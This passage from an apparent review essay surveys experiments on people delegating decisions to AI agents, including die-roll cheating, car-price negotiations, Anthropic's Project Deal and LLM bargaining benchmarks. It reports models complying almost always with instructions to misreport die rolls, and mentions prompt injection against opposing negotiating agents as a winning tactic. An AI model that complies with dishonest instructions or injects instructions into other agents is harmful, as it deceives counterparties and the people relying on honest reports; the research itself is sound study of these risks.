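Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's moral discomfort with lying explicitly. Someone who writes a rule has to state that a two should become a six, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out how to earn more. Some people may have turned the dial without realising that the only way to earn more was to lie. The formats also gave people different numbers of options, which makes the shares hard to compare exactly. But the main results held when the researchers compared the average reported rolls instead, and when they relabelled the dial to mention only how much priority profit should have.

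The drop from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules was unexpected. In bargaining experiments by de Melo and colleagues, people made more generous offers when they programmed agents than when they bargained in person. So deciding in advance through a machine doesn't reliably make people behave better. Unlike the die rolls, which had no visible victim, the bargaining offers affected another player.

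Cheating in these experiments is not an error by the benchmark used for biases, at least for someone who cares only about money. The experiments matter because the same person with the same incentives asked for different things depending on the form of the instruction. A study of passed-on biases could therefore get a different result if people write rules than if they set a goal. For example, an investor who tells an agent to "maximise returns" never has to decide what it should do with losing shares, and so may pass on less of the disposition effect than one who writes a rule for every case, though these experiments did not test that.

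Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and AI models. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate among people who wrote rules. The writers did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from humans.

Human and AI agents behaved very differently, however, when the instructions asked for full cheating. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Many of the human agents reported honestly, although they would have earned more by complying. Adding a warning to the models' prompts reduced compliance. The most effective warning was an outright ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the user's instructions, but it is hard to write such a specific ban for every task in which someone might cheat.

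All four models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The result is relevant to biases because a human proxy sometimes refuses an order, and these models rarely did. An order never to sell at a loss is unwise but not dishonest, so an agent would have much less reason to refuse it than a dishonest one. It could still tell the client what the order is likely to cost.

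## People whose agents negotiate for them

In the lottery experiment, the agent's choice was final, but in a negotiation another party has to agree, so the effect of one person's instructions depends on how someone else's agent responds. In one experiment with real principals, the instructions accounted for most of the difference between good and bad deals. In another, also with real principals, telling an agent to bargain hard had no detectable effect once the researchers allowed for the sellers' asking prices.

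### One car and hundreds of instructions

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would negotiate the sale of a used 2020 Toyota Camry. Each participant wrote one set for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's. The seller could instead trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could instead buy from a dealer for $22,000. Any price in between was better for both, so they had a surplus of $4,000 to divide, and neither got any of it if they failed to agree.

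Participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Their bonus was the average surplus won by their two agents, divided by 1,000, so someone whose agents always got half the surplus earned $2. In a comparison group, people took one role each and negotiated with one another in real time.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that outcomes varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people did, even though the agents all had the same model, facts and goal. According to *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, which sells simulated shoppers and so has an interest in the result, the variance was 16.5% higher with agents. This is a modest difference, equal to a standard deviation about 8% higher. About 14% of deals between agents split the surplus evenly, compared with about 35% of deals between people.

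Because each agent met many others, the researchers could break down the results:

seller's share = average + effect of seller's instructions + effect of buyer's instructions + chance

According to eLLMo, the two sets of instructions explained about 73% of the variation. The rest came from chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Imas and colleagues also converted the text of the instructions into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and these explained 63%. The writers' personal characteristics explained about 17%.

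The two larger figures show that the wording mattered, but they are weaker evidence about the people who wrote it. Each participant wrote only one set of instructions per role, so the effect of the person can't be separated from the effect of that particular text. The 73% could therefore include differences that would have changed if participants had written their instructions on another day. The 17% is better evidence that people's lasting traits influence their agents, but it leaves most of the variation between instructions unexplained.

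### Reversed effects and machine fluency

According to eLLMo, women who sold the car in person did worse than men, but agents that women had instructed to sell it did better than men's agents. Imas and colleagues report that some personality traits also had different effects with agents than in person. The agents had no information about who had written their instructions, so these differences must have come through the text of those instructions.

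One possible explanation for this reversal is that someone who finds it awkward to refuse an offer in a live exchange has no trouble writing "refuse" in advance. In the earlier experiments with pre-programmed agents, people also chose differently when they had to decide beforehand. Models may also respond well to a negotiating style that costs people money in person. Different participants negotiated in person and instructed agents, so the reversal is between group averages. Nobody has shown that the same woman would do badly in person and well through an agent.

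A reversed effect is hard to call a bias that persists. The principal's traits clearly affect the agent's results, but the agent doesn't do what the principal would have done. A client could be wrong to expect to be talked down as easily through an agent as in person.

Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to write instructions that make an agent pursue the writer's own goal. They found that this ability varied widely and that people's characteristics partly predicted it. "Specification hazard" is the related risk that incomplete instructions leave the agent pursuing something else. For instance, an agent told to be reasonable and close the deal might accept $18,500 for the car. The person who wrote those instructions might care about fairness, fear losing the sale, or not have expected the agent to take "reasonable" so seriously. The price alone isn't enough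 to tell which explanation is right, and only the fear of losing the sale looks like the kind of bias that economists have measured with gambles.

### What a shared goal can reveal

In the lottery experiment, people might have wanted their agent to choose better than they had. Here, the researchers set the aim, so instructions are worse if they lead an agent to win less surplus than other agents in the same role.

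Imas and colleagues argue that differences in taste, including risk aversion, should therefore not affect the outcomes, but this is only approximately true. Holding out for $21,500 raises the chance of no deal, so a cautious person could decide against it. But with at most $4 at stake, expected utility gives little reason for caution, so most of the variation probably reflects differences in skill and in beliefs about what works.

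The design is much less informative about loss aversion. No seller had paid anything for the car, and the worst normal result was a surplus of zero, so participants had nothing to lose. A loss-averse person might have expected a half share and treated anything less as a loss, but the researchers would have needed to measure or change that expectation to find out.

The car experiment can't isolate anchoring because everyone saw the same two values, $18,000 and $22,000. If these numbers pulled all the writers towards $20,000, the average price would change, but the pull wouldn't make one person's results differ from another's. An experiment on anchoring would have to give different people different irrelevant numbers, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their rigged wheel. The car experiment therefore shows that something about the person affects the agent's results, but not whether either of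 these biases is part of it.

### Real belongings in an office market

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), participants had their own goods and their own ideas of what those goods were worth. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers went into the agents' instructions, and the agents then traded on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

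Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, though participants didn't know which. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

| Comparison | Estimated difference | Statistically significant |
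|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku as seller | Price $2.68 higher for the same item | Yes |
| Opus instead of Haiku as buyer | Price $2.45 lower for the same item | Yes |
| Opus instead of Haiku in either role | About two more deals per person | Yes |
| Seller asked for aggressive bargaining | Item 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell | No |
| The same, after allowing for asking prices | Price about $1 higher | No |
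| Buyer asked for aggressive bargaining | Price $0.56 higher | No |

The median price was $12, so the differences between models were substantial. The same broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

People did not seem to notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the goods and prices that Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's. This is weak evidence that people don't notice the difference, because the split leans towards Opus and, with so few people, only a much stronger preference would rule out chance. People were also ranking whole bundles of goods, and getting the right item may matter more to them than saving $2.50 on it.

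One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste well, but his taste was a poor guide to what he still needed. An agent that learns from past purchases could easily make the same mistake.

### Explaining the disagreement

Anthropic notes that its finding is in some tension with the car experiment. Part of this tension arises because the two studies used different measures. Imas and colleagues looked at everything in the text, while Anthropic had Claude read each interview and decide whether the person had asked for aggressive bargaining. Instructions could therefore matter a great deal even if bargaining aggressively didn't help.

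In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. They ran more than 120,000 negotiations between the agents, a total that later passed 180,000. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, friendly and empathetic agents consistently did better, and Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that cold or ruthless ones tended to do worse. The participants chose their own styles, so the people who wrote warm prompts may also have been better at writing prompts. Some successful techniques had little to do with warmth. One was prompt injection, which means slipping the other agent text that it treats as an instruction, so machine fluency (skill at instructing AI agents) may include knowing how to exploit a model.

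Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, but Project Deal was small, and its estimates for instructions are imprecise. The published figures imply a 95% range for the effect of aggressive buying from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50. That range includes the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus, so aggressive instructions might have saved buyers as much as the better model did, or they might have made buyers pay more.

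Bargaining skill and style also had less room to matter in Anthropic's market than in the car sale, because competition could set the price. Apart from two fixed alternatives, the car's buyer and seller could deal only with each other, and they had $4,000 to divide. At Anthropic, an agent could go to another seller, and several buyers could compete for one item. Opus asked $60 for a laboratory-grown ruby and sold it for $65 because other agents bid the price up.

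Another explanation is that the interviewed participants had help with their instructions, unlike those in the car experiment. Claude interviewed them, and the researchers turned their answers into instructions. People who would have written poor instructions by themselves may therefore have ended up with adequate ones. In the lottery experiment, Claude also described people's choices more accurately than they did themselves. If this explanation is right, a good interview would reduce differences in machine fluency, though neither experiment compared interviews with written instructions.

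Imas and colleagues report that better models made little difference to the car negotiations, while in Project Deal, the advantage came from having a better model than the other party. These results conflict less than they appear to, because if the agents on both sides improve equally, neither side necessarily gains an advantage.

### Asking prices and budgets

Goods from sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. To adjust for this, Anthropic measured where the final price fell between each seller's minimum and asking price. This adjustment may also have removed the effect of a seller's bias, which could have reached the agent through the asking price.

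Suppose two people own the same kind of bicycle. One considers only what it is worth today, while the other remembers what it cost and treats any price much lower than that as a loss.

| Seller | Minimum | Asking price | Sale price | Position in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the original price | $40 | $60 | $50 | Halfway |
| Counts from the original price | $66 | $86 | $76 | Halfway |

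The second owner's reference point raised the price by $26, and with a less willing buyer it would have prevented the sale. By Anthropic's measure, though, the two agents did equally well and the owners' attitudes made no difference. The bias entered through the two numbers before any bargaining began. Even if an instruction about style had no effect, the agent could still have passed on everything that makes owners overvalue their belongings.

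Project Deal leaves open whether a reference point survives delegation. Sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining may have owned better things, and no two people in the market were selling the same object. Fewer than 40% of the items listed in the real market sold. Owners may have asked too much, as they did with the coffee mugs, or the unsold items may have been things that nobody in the office wanted.

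In simulated shopping, the budget a buyer gives an agent can have a similar effect. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had one model act as the buyer and another as the seller, negotiating over the prices of real consumer products. Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, a law firm's summary of such research, describes agents that were told to get the best deal but quickly accepted any offer within a high budget. Users with high budgets paid 10% more on average for the same products. Some agents with low budgets made the opposite mistake and kept pressing for a discount after the seller had stated its lowest price.

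An agent told to get the best deal should seek the lowest available price, even when that is well below the client's budget. Agents that stop bargaining once they reach the budget are treating a limit as a target. This is a flaw in the model, but it allows the client's own errors to affect the price. Someone who judges a fair price by an inflated "was" price on a website will set a higher budget, and the agent will then spend more. The client could keep the limit and add a lower target, or leave out the limit and approve the final price personally.

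### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Approving the price in person also has a drawback, which Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) measured with 243 people in *Choose Your Agent*. Participants traded chips of several colours in groups of three. Each colour had a different private value for each player, so some swaps made both sides better off. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined.

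Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adviser suggested a move, which the player could use or ignore. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate moved for the player without asking. Players chose on each turn whether to use the help. The table shows the group's average gain as a share of the largest possible gain, and the share of players who said they would choose each kind of help for another game.

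| Help available | Share of possible gain | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 21% |
| Adviser | 54% | 44% |
| Coach | 56% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62% | 19% |

The improvement with the delegate was statistically significant by itself, but not after a correction for testing three kinds of help. It was still the only improvement large enough to matter much.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a human filter. The model's proposals created more value than people's did in all three games, but players who asked the adviser for an offer sent it unchanged only 71% of the time. After hearing from the coach, players kept their own offer 70% of the time. Their changes moved the trades back towards what people do without help. When software only assists, a person's habits can therefore still affect a decision that the software had handled better.

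It is less clear which habits these were. Zhu and colleagues mention caution and social norms, and the delegate did propose larger and more lopsided swaps than people were used to. Reluctance to part with one's own chips, as with the mugs, is a less likely explanation because the chips were worth fixed sums of money. In the mug experiments, tokens with a fixed cash value changed hands about as often as theory predicts. However, nobody measured the players' loss aversion, and some of the refusals may have come from distrust, since the players had not been told that the model was better at the game than people.

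Players used the model for about half of their offers but only about a quarter of their replies to other people's offers. A dislike of unfair treatment mainly affects those replies, so a person can let the model make their offers and still reject a profitable deal because it seems unfair.

Players who chose to use the AI delegate gained slightly more than players without any AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Roughly half of the total improvement went to players who weren't using the delegate, because its offers left more for the other side. That result is also uncertain, but it would help explain why players saw little reason to prefer the delegate.

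### Patience and the choice of model

When agents don't represent real people, researchers can compare the agents' behavior directly with theory. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between an agent for a supplier and an agent for a retailer, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the retailer's agent knew whether demand would be high or low. The benchmark was an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own, given its beliefs about the other.

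The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and secured 95.4% of the available profit, but they took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Together, the weakest models from each company accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable models never did. The agents had been told to reject such contracts, so accepting one is an error by any standard, and this error seems to disappear as models improve.

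The division of the profit followed capability less closely. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The conditions were the same for all of them, so these splits can't all have matched the equilibrium. Alibaba's most capable model was also the weakest seller against other companies' models, keeping 27% of the profit. This qualifies the lesson of Project Deal, where both models came from one company. A client's share may depend on a tendency of the model that the client wouldn't notice and a test of general ability wouldn't reveal.

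The instructions had a larger effect still when they concerned patience. Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor, δ, and told both agents the two values. At a δ of 0.9, a profit is worth 10% less for each round of delay. If both sides also know the demand, and there is no limit on the number of rounds, a classic result by the economist Ariel Rubinstein gives the share of whoever makes the first offer:

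first proposer's share = (1 − δ of the other side) ÷ (1 − δ of the first side × δ of the other side)

If both patience values are 0.9, a buyer who goes first gets 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or 53%. If only the buyer's value falls to 0.4, the share drops to 0.1 ÷ 0.64, or 16%. If only the seller's value falls to 0.4, the buyer gets 94%. Impatient negotiators accept less because they lose more by refusing. In the experiment, where demand was private, patience explained 90% of the variation in shares that the main design produced. That figure is high partly because the researchers varied patience over a wide range.

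People can choose what to tell an agent about their patience, even though they usually cannot choose how patient they are. Agents can exchange ten offers in a few minutes, so a client who dislikes waiting loses almost nothing if the agent holds out for another round. If the client writes that the matter is urgent, the agent may give away money to save seconds. This would be an unusual kind of passed-on bias, because the client describes their dislike of waiting accurately but the agent gets a bad result by applying it to the wrong unit of time. Liang and Xu set the numbers themselves, so it is still unknown how often real clients make this mistake.

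### What people accept from an AI that divides money

An agent that behaves exactly like the person it represents may still get a different result, because other people may react differently to it. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in Britain how appropriate it was to keep different amounts of £10 and give the rest to a stranger. Half judged a person's decision, and half judged the same decision made by a language model acting for that person. Participants earned a bonus for giving the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion.

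People rated an even split the most appropriate choice whether a person or a model made it. But they rated eight of the eleven possible divisions, including the even split, as less appropriate when a model chose them. The even split's rating was about 0.2 lower on a scale from −1 to 1. Someone who delegates a fair decision to a model may therefore get slightly less credit for it.

In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged refusals in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. They considered it more acceptable to refuse an offer when a model had made it, but the difference was clear only for generous offers, which gave the responder at least 60% of the money. Perhaps people suspect a mistake or a trick when software is generous, but the experiment didn't test this. The participants had no objection to a model refusing an unfair offer on someone's behalf.

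These are judgements about what is proper, made by people with no share in the money, and they may not predict what a real counterparty would do. But they suggest that people still hold a principal to the usual standard when software makes the decision. In the car negotiations, agents whose principals had told them to win as much as possible reached an even split less than half as often as people did. Anyone who would be embarrassed to take $3,900 of a $4,000 surplus in person should probably tell their agent so.
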